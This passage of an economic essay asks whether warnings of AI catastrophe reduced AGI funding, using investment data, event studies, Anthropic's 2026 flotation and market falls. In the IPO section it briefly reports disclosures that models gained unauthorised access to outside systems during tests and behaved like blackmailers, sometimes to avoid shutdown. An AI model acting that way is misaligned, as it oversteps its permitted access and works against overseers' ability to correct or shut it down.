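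When a data centre serves both researchers and customers, outsiders can only roughly estimate how much of its compute goes to each. Google says that about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, but that half includes companies paying to use Google's Gemini models as well as unrelated customers. Epoch's estimate of the compute that DeepMind used in December 2025 therefore ranges from the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That range is too wide to show whether alarm about AI reduced the true figure by, for example, a tenth.

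### A reduction is a gap, not a fall

Funding can rise every year and still be lower than it would have been. A reduction is therefore the difference between actual funding and its counterfactual, meaning what funding would have been without the alarm. The two are related as follows:

actual = counterfactual − deterred − diverted + attracted

When fear of AI risk deters funding for AGI research or diverts it to safety work, only the money that other funders do not replace counts as a reduction.

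In an invented example, annual spending on AGI research rises from 100 to 184, but would have reached 200 without any alarm. Frightened investors withhold 30, and others replace 10 of that, so 20 is deterred. Another 6 goes to safety research instead. Alarm also brings in 10, perhaps from a government that wants to have AGI before its rival does.

184 = 200 − 20 − 6 + 10

Alarm has reduced funding for AGI research by 16, or 8% of what it would have been, while spending rose by 84%. A measure of all AI spending would show a loss of only 10, because it still includes the 6 that went to safety research.

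The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't show how large its parts are. Actual funding would also be 184 if alarm had deterred 60 and attracted 44. Alarm would then have changed who pays for AGI research much more than the total they pay, and complaints about lost investors and about hype would both be right.

Funding can also fall without fear having reduced it. Suppose spending falls from 100 to 70 in a year full of warnings, because interest rates rise and customers cancel their subscriptions. If spending would have fallen to 70 without the warnings, fear didn't reduce it. If the warnings inspired a defence programme, and spending would have fallen to 65 without that programme, fear raised funding by 5.

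It would be easy to make this mistake with Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. Revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit to a loss, but the September warnings came only at the end of the quarter. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, and Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to customers who disliked some of its models. Its compute spending also rose, and in the third quarter it exceeded the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports for the first six months of the year.

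### Telling the causes apart

Several kinds of evidence can help estimate what funding would have been without a warning, and timing is the simplest. Any reduction caused by a warning must come after it, but the delay depends on the funder. Share prices can move within minutes, a government budget takes a year or more to change, and a lab may keep paying for a data centre under a contract it signed long before. Steady spending in October 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the September warnings had no effect. New contracts and the terms of the next funding round would be better evidence.

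A funder's stated reason is easier to believe if the funder's other choices are consistent with it. An investor who cites fear of extinction for turning down a frontier lab, but then buys shares in the lab's chip supplier, probably had another reason.

An analyst can estimate what AGI funding would have been without fear of AI risk by comparing it with funding for a field, such as quantum computing, that faces the same interest rates and investors but no warnings of catastrophe. If funding for quantum computing doubled while AGI funding rose from 100 to 184, the analyst would infer that AGI funding would have reached 200 without the fear, which therefore reduced it by 16. This assumes that the two fields would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is hard to believe of AGI research after ChatGPT. The method also overstates the reduction if frightened investors moved their money into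 quantum computing, because that field then grew faster than it otherwise would have.

For companies with traded shares, economists can use an event study. They first establish when the market learned of a warning. Then they take perhaps 200 earlier trading days and estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Economists attribute it to the news if nothing else important happened to the company that day.

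Suppose a chip company has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day of a warning the market falls by 1%, so its shares should fall by 1.5%. They fall by 4%, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.5%. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, chance alone would produce one at least that big, up or down, on about one day in five, so a single case is weak evidence that the warning caused the fall. If ten warnings on separate days had an average abnormal return of −2.5%, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, and chance alone would very rarely produce an average that far from zero.

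Event studies are less useful for the companies that matter most here. Anthropic's shares had never traded publicly when it amended its prospectus on 17 November 2026, so a study of the September warnings would have to use the share prices of its suppliers and part-owners, such as Amazon and Alphabet, which have many other businesses. A company whose share price falls also may not cut research, particularly if it has plenty of cash. And investors can take a warning from the head of an AI lab as a sign that AI may be dangerous, that governments may restrict it, and that it may be more powerful than they had thought. The abnormal return combines their reactions to all of these, so a return near zero could mean that investors ignored the warning or that their fears and hopes cancelled out.

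## Whether warnings of catastrophe put investors off

If warnings of catastrophe put off many private investors, AI companies should have found it harder to raise money after the warnings of 2014 and 2015, after those of 2023, and after September 2026.

### Investment since 2013

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives yearly figures for AI investment back to 2013. Its broadest total includes private investment such as venture capital, minority stakes, public share offerings, and mergers and acquisitions. The AI Index also counts newly funded AI companies. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reprints that count up to 2024, and the Stanford report adds the figure for 2025.

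| Year | Corporate investment in AI, $ billion | Change | Newly funded AI companies | Wave of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | | 495 | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% | 568 | *Superintelligence*; Hawking and Musk |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% | 572 | Open letter (January) |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% | 712 | |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% | 983 | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | 1,234 | |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | 1,198 | |
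| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 1,406 | |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 1,876 | |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 1,601 | |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 1,891 | Pause letter (March); extinction statement (May) |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | 2,049 | |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | 3,499 | |

Investment grew by about a third in each of 2014, 2015 and 2016, so the first wave of warnings had no visible effect on the total. The number of companies fits deterrence a little better. It rose by 15% in 2014 but by less than 1% in 2015, the year after Hawking and Musk gave their warnings. However, it rose by 24% in 2016, when the warnings were still recent, and stalled again in 2019 without a new wave, so the 2015 stall may well be chance.

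The biggest fall came in 2022, before the pause letter. The US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 4% that year, which hurts young companies most because their profits are furthest in the future. Our World in Data warns in *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) that interest rates and investors' mood can move the private part of this series for reasons unrelated to AI, and that one large deal can cause a spike.

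Investment fell during a wave of alarm only in 2023. About three-quarters of that fall was in mergers and acquisitions, which dropped from $121.4 billion to $82.3 billion. When one company buys another, the money goes to the old shareholders, so fewer takeovers needn't mean less research. Private investment fell by only 8%, from $113.0 billion to $104.3 billion, after falling 22% the year before, and the number of newly funded companies rose by 18%. The decline in private investment was therefore slowing in the year of the letter, which makes a large deterrent effect unlikely. A small effect is still possible, because ChatGPT was attracting money over the same months and private investment might have risen without the warnings.

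Private investment then grew to $151.5 billion in 2024 and $344.7 billion in 2025. YouGov's polls found that Americans' fear of extinction eased between 2023 and the end of 2024, so if fear deters investors, they may have come back as it faded. But the same polls found concern rising again by mid-2025, and private investment more than doubled that year.

Comparing investment in different kinds of AI is more useful than looking at the total. Private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images or code and includes the frontier labs' language models, more than tripled in 2025 to $170.9 billion. That implies that investment in all other AI grew by less than 85%. If alarm were driving money from AGI into kinds of AI that look safer, investment in generative AI should have grown more slowly than the rest. Generative AI also had the fastest-growing products, so alarm may have kept investment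 in it from growing even faster, but investors were clearly not leaving the part of the field that the warnings are about.

A few very large deals dominate these totals. Stanford HAI counts 28 private deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone equals about 12% of the year's private investment. Dozens of small funds could have refused to invest in AI without visibly changing the totals. The number of newly funded companies, which rose by 71%, is a better guide to how widely investors were willing to take part. However, a company needs only one willing investor to be counted.

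### What the largest companies spend

Private investment figures leave out what big technology companies spend on their own data centres and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had more than $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a blog post that tallies the companies' results. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives matching figures for Alphabet's quarter and for Amazon's and Microsoft's plans for the year. Fitzgerald also tracks how the companies' forecasts for 2026 changed:

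| Planned capital expenditure for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft caused the tiny drop between July and October. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that other companies had delivered data-centre capacity late and that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. A frightened company could use late deliveries as an excuse to spend less, but Microsoft's spending rose from the previous quarter, and Meta raised the bottom of its forecast range by as much as Microsoft cut its forecast.

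The 2026 figures mostly reflect older orders, so the companies' forecasts for 2027 are better evidence of how the September warnings affected spending. About seven weeks after the warnings began, Alphabet said it expected its capital expenditure to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon said it expected to spend "meaningfully more". But the companies were not entirely free to choose how much to spend. Alphabet had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September.

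Investors did react badly to some of this spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% after its results, the worst trading day in its history, and Amazon's fell by about 7%. Chittum reports that both companies had missed analysts' forecasts. Investors worried that Google's search business was growing more slowly and that AI might replace it, which was a commercial worry rather than a fear of catastrophe. Shares in Microsoft, whose cloud business was growing quickly, rose by about 4% despite its enormous costs.

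Outside investors may soon have more influence over these companies. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, and that it was negative in the third quarter for all of them except Microsoft. A company that spends more than it takes in has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Lenders who feared AI, for whatever reason, could therefore restrain Amazon or Meta in 2027 in a way they could not a few years ago.

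### What investors say they fear

Peck's interviews for Axios, described earlier, came out on 10 September 2026, the week of the Anthropic researcher's resignation. Neither Naveen Sarma of S&P nor Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought extinction warnings were putting investors off. Singh thought the main reason was that the companies had grown so fast that investors were concentrating on potential revenue. He thought the attention was welcome, as Anthropic was about to go public.

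Neither of the dissenters, Paul Kedrosky and Mark Malek, mentioned an investor who had refused to buy because AI might kill people. Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map", and Malek found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the odds of AI endangering humanity. But the worries they described were about government stakes and operational failures.

Four interviews are too few to represent a market. Sarma and Singh analyze companies for investors, so they know what their clients ask about but may not know what keeps a client from investing. All four interviewees spoke before Amodei asked the labs to slow down together. An investor who dismisses predictions of extinction can still worry about a chief executive who wants his industry to develop its product more slowly.

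Bank of America's monthly survey of professional fund managers covers many more people. One question is which "tail risk", an unlikely but very damaging event, worries them most. On 15 September, a week after the warnings began, Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026) reported that a third chose an uncontrolled rise in the interest that governments and companies pay on their bonds. That was still the most common answer in October, when 23% chose an AI bubble. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), the bubble came first in November with 34%, followed by concern about whether cloud companies could repay their growing debts.

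The managers also acted on their doubts about AI. Their "net overweight" in technology, the share holding more than their benchmark minus the share holding less, fell from 37% in October to 12% in November. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo, reports that 52% expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020. The bank's strategists called this a "pause AI capex" signal. The wording resembles that of the 2023 letter, but the signal has nothing to do with safety.

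The timing doesn't suggest fear of catastrophe either. Fund managers barely changed their positions in the first weeks after the September warnings, and they turned against technology shares after the midterm elections and the share fall of 5 November. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) cites Reuters as linking the change to worries that data centre construction would slow after the elections. If one of the cloud companies cuts its spending in early 2027, the survey is a good reason to suspect debt and doubtful profits before the warnings, even though the cut would come only a few months after them.

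None of the reported answers mentions AI escaping control. The bank may not have offered that answer, so the survey can't rule out that some managers feared it. It does show that most fund managers were much more worried about something else, or at least said they were.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is the hardest test so far of whether investors will fund a company that says its product may be lethal. In September, as the warnings spread, Semafor joked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) about how lawyers would word that danger in the list of risks that companies going public must publish. In the actual list, available to investors from 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes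 that the company also acknowledged this concern "within our organization" in the prospectus, and that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The list of risks took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in the list Meta published before its IPO. Some of the risks had already begun to appear. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, sometimes to try to avoid being shut down.

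Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The hostility would come from people who think Anthropic is too alarmed about AI. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to give the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, including in fully autonomous weapons. An investor who stayed away because of that dispute would have been worried about the government rather than AI.

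Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of such sales. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought it played down the danger by treating most failures to make AI behave as intended as ordinary technical problems. Both may be right, since the warning was extraordinary for a share prospectus but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's own staff were saying. Investors expect prospectuses to list every conceivable disaster, partly because disclosing a risk makes a company harder to sue over it, so many buyers may have skimmed the passage on extinction along with the rest. Still, after September they almost certainly knew about it.

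Investors bought more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. Euronews' *Anthropic targets valuation of up to $1.4 trillion for blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that on 10 November the company proposed to raise up to $64 billion at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, before the September warnings. The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO* reported that on 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the marketed range of $70 to $78. The company had also raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million, and the $81.3 billion sale was the largest flotation on record.

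The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they briefly reached $114.99. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The following morning they were down about 6% in early trading. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion.

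If fear of catastrophe had been holding back Anthropic's funding, we would expect the company to have cut its price or sold fewer shares, and it did neither. The closing price of $97.17 suggests that it could have asked for more, since the same 1.127 billion shares would have raised about $16 billion more at that price. However, companies often set their price low so that the first buyers make a profit.

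Seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares at $83 in a private sale. These purchases are weaker evidence of investors' confidence, because several of the buyers, including Nvidia and Google, sell Anthropic chips or computing power and want it to keep buying. Nvidia's purchase in November is still notable, because its chief executive had complained in January that doom talk was scaring people out of investing in AI, and Anthropic is the company best known for such talk.

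Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the benefit of humanity alongside its shareholders' profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this might make some investors value the shares less. But an investor who is alarmed about AI and still wants to invest in it may choose Anthropic because it talks about the danger, which makes the company a less demanding test of whether warnings put investors off. Its success doesn't show that a lab with a worse reputation for safety would have sold its shares as easily after the same warnings. And if alarm moved money from OpenAI to Anthropic, it would have changed who builds AGI without reducing total funding.

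### Can anyone price extinction?

One objection to all this evidence is that investors have no reason to react to the risk of extinction, even if it is real. A hedge is an investment that pays out when something goes wrong, as fire insurance does, but nobody could collect on a hedge against human extinction. Peck ends by remarking that existential risk is "hard to hedge". On this view, we can't judge how dangerous AI is from high share prices, because investors could act calmly while privately expecting the worst.

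The price of Anthropic's shares is no evidence that AI is safe. Investors may ignore a warning because they think it is false or because they can't do anything about it. The lab gets their money in both cases, so their reason doesn't matter when asking whether alarm has reduced funding.

The risk of extinction can also affect a rational investor's decisions. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper whose analysis and text were produced by AI agents, presents an economic model in which people who fear that AI will take their income buy AI shares as a kind of insurance. This pushes up the share price. The risk of extinction lowers it somewhat, because AI shares pay best in the same futures in which AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

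A small invented example shows why. Suppose AI is equally likely to become extremely powerful or to stay much as it is. A share in an AI lab will pay $200 in the first case and $20 in the second, while a share in a supermarket chain will pay $100 in both. Without any danger, the lab's share is worth $110 on average and the supermarket's $100. Now suppose extremely powerful AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone, which makes both shares worthless to their owners:

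lab: 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 90

supermarket: 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 90

An investor who believed the warnings would no longer see an advantage in an AI lab's shares over a supermarket's, even though the supermarket's shares would give no protection against a catastrophe. That investor would therefore pay less for AI shares relative to others. The effect is weaker for someone who plans to sell next year, since they mainly care what the next buyer will pay. This may be why professional fund managers give so little attention to a danger that might arrive in a decade.

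The objection also applies only to extinction. Investors would survive a smaller catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders could lose their whole investment, so they have good selfish reasons to care about such warnings. The strong demand for the shares suggests that most buyers thought such a disaster unlikely, or thought the possible profits were worth the risk.

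*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) proposes another way to find out what investors believe, using interest rates and asset prices. If investors expected AGI to make everyone rich, interest rates would be high, and so would the price of whatever AGI needs. If they expected it to kill or disempower people, interest rates would also be high, but share prices would be low, because people would rather spend their money than save it for a future they might not have. The paper concluded that investors thought transformative AGI by 2043 was improbable. Investors who don't expect AGI have no reason to fear it, which would explain their calm even if they weren't hedging. The test is imprecise, however, because inflation or government borrowing can also raise interest rates. Either could explain the rising bond yields that worried fund managers in September 2026.

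*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) looks for investors' fears in share prices more directly, using 7,787 articles about AI risk that *The Wall Street Journal* published between 2016 and 2025. It sorts the news by type of risk and first estimates how strongly each company's shares move with each type. It then tests whether the more exposed shares earned higher returns:

return = constant + λ × exposure

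If λ is reliably different from zero, investors treat that type of news as a risk that matters for returns. The study uses an MIT classification and found clear differences between four types. One of them, misinformation, had a positive λ in all 30 versions of the test, a result the study connects with earlier research on uncertainty about government policy. The classification puts AI that escapes human control, the fear most relevant here, in a separate category, so the strongest finding does not cover it. The data also stop before the warnings of September 2026.

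### The investors who stayed away

Flotations and funding totals have another weakness as evidence, because they record only the people who invested and leave out anyone the warnings put off. Suppose investors had ordered $200 billion of Anthropic's shares and fear had kept away another $50 billion. The company would still have sold every share it offered, and the sale would have looked like a complete success.

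The absence of these investors would have reduced Anthropic's funding only by lowering its share price. With more bidders, Anthropic might have charged, say, 5% more and raised about $4 billion on top of the original $81.3 billion. But by Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the sale, so another $4 billion seems unlikely to have changed how much research it did.

Small companies are more vulnerable to being turned down by investors. A single refusal could matter far more to DeepMind when it was looking for its first backers around 2010 than to Anthropic in 2026. If fear of catastrophe has deterred private investment, the best place to look for the effect is therefore among young AGI companies with few possible backers. These refusals are hard to count, because start-ups that never find a first investor don't appear in the count of newly funded companies, and nobody publishes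 a list of rejected pitches with the reasons.

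## How fear of regulation reaches investors

An investor who thinks AI will never kill anyone can still lose money if enough voters and politicians think it might and regulation follows. Warnings of catastrophe could therefore deter investment even if they convince no investors.

### From alarm to dearer capital

Fear of AI risk can reduce funding through this route only if it makes voters or politicians more hostile to AI. That hostility must also lead to a threat of rules that would cost AI companies money, such as a ban on the most capable models. Investors who take the threat seriously expect lower profits, so they pay less for the companies' shares and charge more for loans. This makes it more expensive for the companies to raise money, and they may cut research.

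Here is an invented example. A lab wants to spend $10 billion on a new model and the computers to train it. If it can sell the model, the project will bring in $13 billion in today's money. If the government blocks the model, the lab can still get $3 billion by renting out the computers. When p is the probability that the government blocks it, the project's expected value in billions of dollars is

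13 × (1 − p) + 3 × p = 13 − 10p

The project is worth its cost as long as p is below 30%. Suppose an election raises investors' estimate of p from 5% to 20%. Expected profit drops from $2.5 billion to $1 billion, which would badly hurt the lab's share price, but the lab should still go ahead. If the estimate rose to 35%, the lab should not proceed. Share prices can therefore fall a long way before any research stops.

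A lower share price also makes it harder to pay for the project. A company that needs $1 billion has to sell 10 million new shares at $100 each, or 12.5 million at $80. Alphabet can use its own revenue instead, but a young company often can't.

Regulation can also raise some companies' profits. If only the largest labs could afford a licence, licensing would protect them from new competitors. Legislators also restrict AI for many reasons, including jobs, copyright and water supplies. An investor loses the same amount whatever the reason, but only losses from restrictions motivated by fear of AI risk count as deterrence.

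### The fall of 5 November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships in the midterm elections on 3 November. The next day, NPR reported, investors were relieved that the result was clear, and shares rose, but data-centre companies' shares were already falling. On Thursday 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. NPR put the loss at more than $2 trillion. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a loss of $2.5 trillion for the Nasdaq 100, which covers the biggest companies in the index. Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, says that seven giant technology companies accounted for about $1 trillion.

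| Company or index | Main business | Change on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) | Chips | −17% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −17% |
| Nebius | Renting out AI chips | −15% |
| Applied Digital, Cipher Digital, IREN | Data centres | more than −14% each |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI chips | −10% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −7.4% |
| S&P 500 | 500 large American companies | −4.4% |
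| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −3.6% |
| Alphabet, Amazon | Advertising, retail and cloud computing | −2.2% each |

The companies closest to AGI research lost least. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all own at least part of a frontier lab, yet they did better than the S&P 500. Companies that make chips or build and rent out data centres lost most. If investors had mainly feared a ban on advanced models, Alphabet should have done worse, although its advertising business would have limited its losses. A ban would hurt chipmakers too, so their losses don't show whether investors mainly feared one.

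A rough version of the event study described earlier points to the same conclusion. If Alphabet's shares normally move 1.1 times as much as the S&P 500 and AMD's move twice as much, the index's 4.4% fall should have come with falls of about 4.8% for Alphabet and 8.8% for AMD. Alphabet did 2.6 percentage points better than expected and AMD about 8 points worse. The index fell largely because of AI shares, so this calculation understates how much the election hurt both companies.

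### The causes that analysts named

Most analysts blamed the prospect of fewer new data centres. Voters objected to data centres' use of electricity and water and to higher power bills. According to Mollman, 41 ballot measures in ten states dealt with data centres, and voters supported restrictions or bans in all but one. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, had promised to immediately halt new approvals until the state had protections in place. Wells Fargo estimates that 27% of planned American data-centre capacity, measured by power, is in Texas. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the capacity that companies expected to add nationwide in 2028.

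Some also blamed regulation of AI itself. David Busch, the chief investment officer of Trajan Wealth, told NPR that investors feared "far more regulations" on the technology as well as resistance to data centres. AFP's *Tech Firms Suffer Bloodbath As US Midterms Fuel AI Fears* (2026) attributed the fall to fear that Democrats would regulate the industry more heavily. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026), by contrast, emphasised slower construction. The difference matters because "AI regulation" can mean a local limit on water use, which has little to do with catastrophe, as well as a national limit on dangerous models.

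Shares in Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX fell particularly sharply. Musk had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect Republicans, and NPR reported that investors feared Democrats would now scrutinise his businesses. SpaceX owns the frontier lab xAI, so a long political fight could reduce funding for AGI research, though the cause would be Musk's politics rather than fear of AI risk.

Investors also had financial doubts before the election. Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies fell 15.7% over eight days in October, amid worries about interest rates and the cost of AI infrastructure. AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds had topped 5.3% that month. By the close on 5 November, CoreWeave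 and Nebius had each lost at least half their value in a month.

These causes can make each other worse. Suppose a dispute over permits delays the $13 billion from the earlier example by two years. If investors require a return of 10% a year, the delayed income is worth $10.7 billion today, still more than the project's cost. If they require 15%, it is worth only $9.8 billion, and the project is no longer worthwhile. An investor who sold after the election could therefore have correctly given either the vote or interest rates as the reason.

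### The following weeks

Share prices partly recovered the next day. AMD rose by about 11%, and Dan Ives, a technology analyst, told Mollman that investors had wrongly treated the election result as the end of AI data centre construction. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* that CoreWeave rose by 24.7% on 11 November and that the S&P 500 had recovered nearly all of its loss. Investors may have decided that the election mattered less than they first thought.

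Investors then had a different reason to sell when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over a personal scandal. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) covers the first reaction. Nvidia's shares fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, according to Bloomberg, as cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). The company reinstated him on 23 November, and AI shares rallied.

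| Date | Nasdaq close | Compared with 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | about 25,730 | +5.8% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | |
| 6 November | 24,579 | +1.1% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | −7.0% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | −0.8% |
| 1 December | 24,800 | +2.0% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | −0.5% |

The figure for 20 November is calculated from the weekly change in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). A week later the Nasdaq was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), which again mentions the industry's costs, borrowing and returns. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) described a recovery on 1 December, but it ended three days later, when Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*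 (2026) reported a 2.4% fall. OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) also mentioned the scrutiny of Huang after advanced Nvidia chips ended up in China.

The Nasdaq was almost exactly as low a month later as on the day of the fall, but investors weren't necessarily still reacting to the election. Even the political risks had changed. On 2 December Nvidia lost more than 3% after lawmakers rejected Huang's explanations, and a fund manager quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) said the market was struggling to price "congressional anger" at the company.

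### The laws investors could have had in mind

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to try to prevent a catastrophe. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would make some of today's AI illegal. If so, the companies that investors fund could lose existing sales as well as future ones.

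The bill has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that improves AI, so even this ban could be very expensive for a frontier lab.

Members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals by 4 December, according to the newsletter *Transformer*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none is law:

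- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders without being told to. Most of it would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block individual models it found dangerous, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for developers.

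President Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. On 6 November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". An investor with a two-year horizon therefore had little reason to expect a federal ban. Someone paying for a data centre that will run into the 2030s had more reason to expect one, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. Governors and local voters can block a data centre without his agreement, which is another reason to think investors were more worried about construction being blocked.

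But the government had already shown that it could force a company to withdraw models without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may buy or use, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement, but an analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

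The withdrawal was a more concrete loss than anything in the bills, because Anthropic could not sell its best products for 19 days. Anthropic still attracted investors, who valued it more highly in November than in May, before the withdrawal. The valuation might have been higher without the withdrawal, but the risk of another one did not keep investors away. It is also unclear how much of this risk comes from fear of AI, because governments mainly use export controls to keep technology from rival countries.

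### How much was fear of catastrophe?

Fear of catastrophe probably caused little of the fall on 5 November. The Nasdaq reached its record on 6 October, about four weeks after the September warnings began and after Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill. Investors could have sold then if they thought the warnings would soon lead to ruinous laws. The election did make such laws more likely, so a delayed reaction is possible. But in *Newsweek*'s scorecard of members of Congress, which Mollman describes, the two parties had fairly similar average scores in several areas of AI policy and very different ones on data centres. A change of party control should therefore have affected investors' expectations about data centres most.

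The analysts quoted in the Reuters report on the fall talked about permits, power grids, water, borrowing and share prices. None mentioned AI escaping control or killing people. But they may not have looked closely at why voters were angry. Someone afraid of superintelligence can't vote on it directly but can vote against a data centre. The Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne mentions voters' wariness about AI alongside their power bills. If the September warnings added to that wariness, alarm about AI contributed to the fall even though the quoted analysts didn't mention it.

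A survey could test this by asking people who voted for restrictions whether they would have done so if data centres had used no local water and had not raised bills. It would also need to ask those who said yes for their reasons, since they might be worried about jobs. Without such evidence, it would be wrong to attribute the whole $2 trillion to alarm, and there is no good basis for choosing a fraction.

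### Testing earlier AI laws

California's SB 1047 would be a better test than an election because it was written specifically to prevent AI catastrophes. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on Sunday 29 September 2024. An event study could measure the abnormal returns of Alphabet and Meta the next day, which should have been positive if investors had feared the bill.

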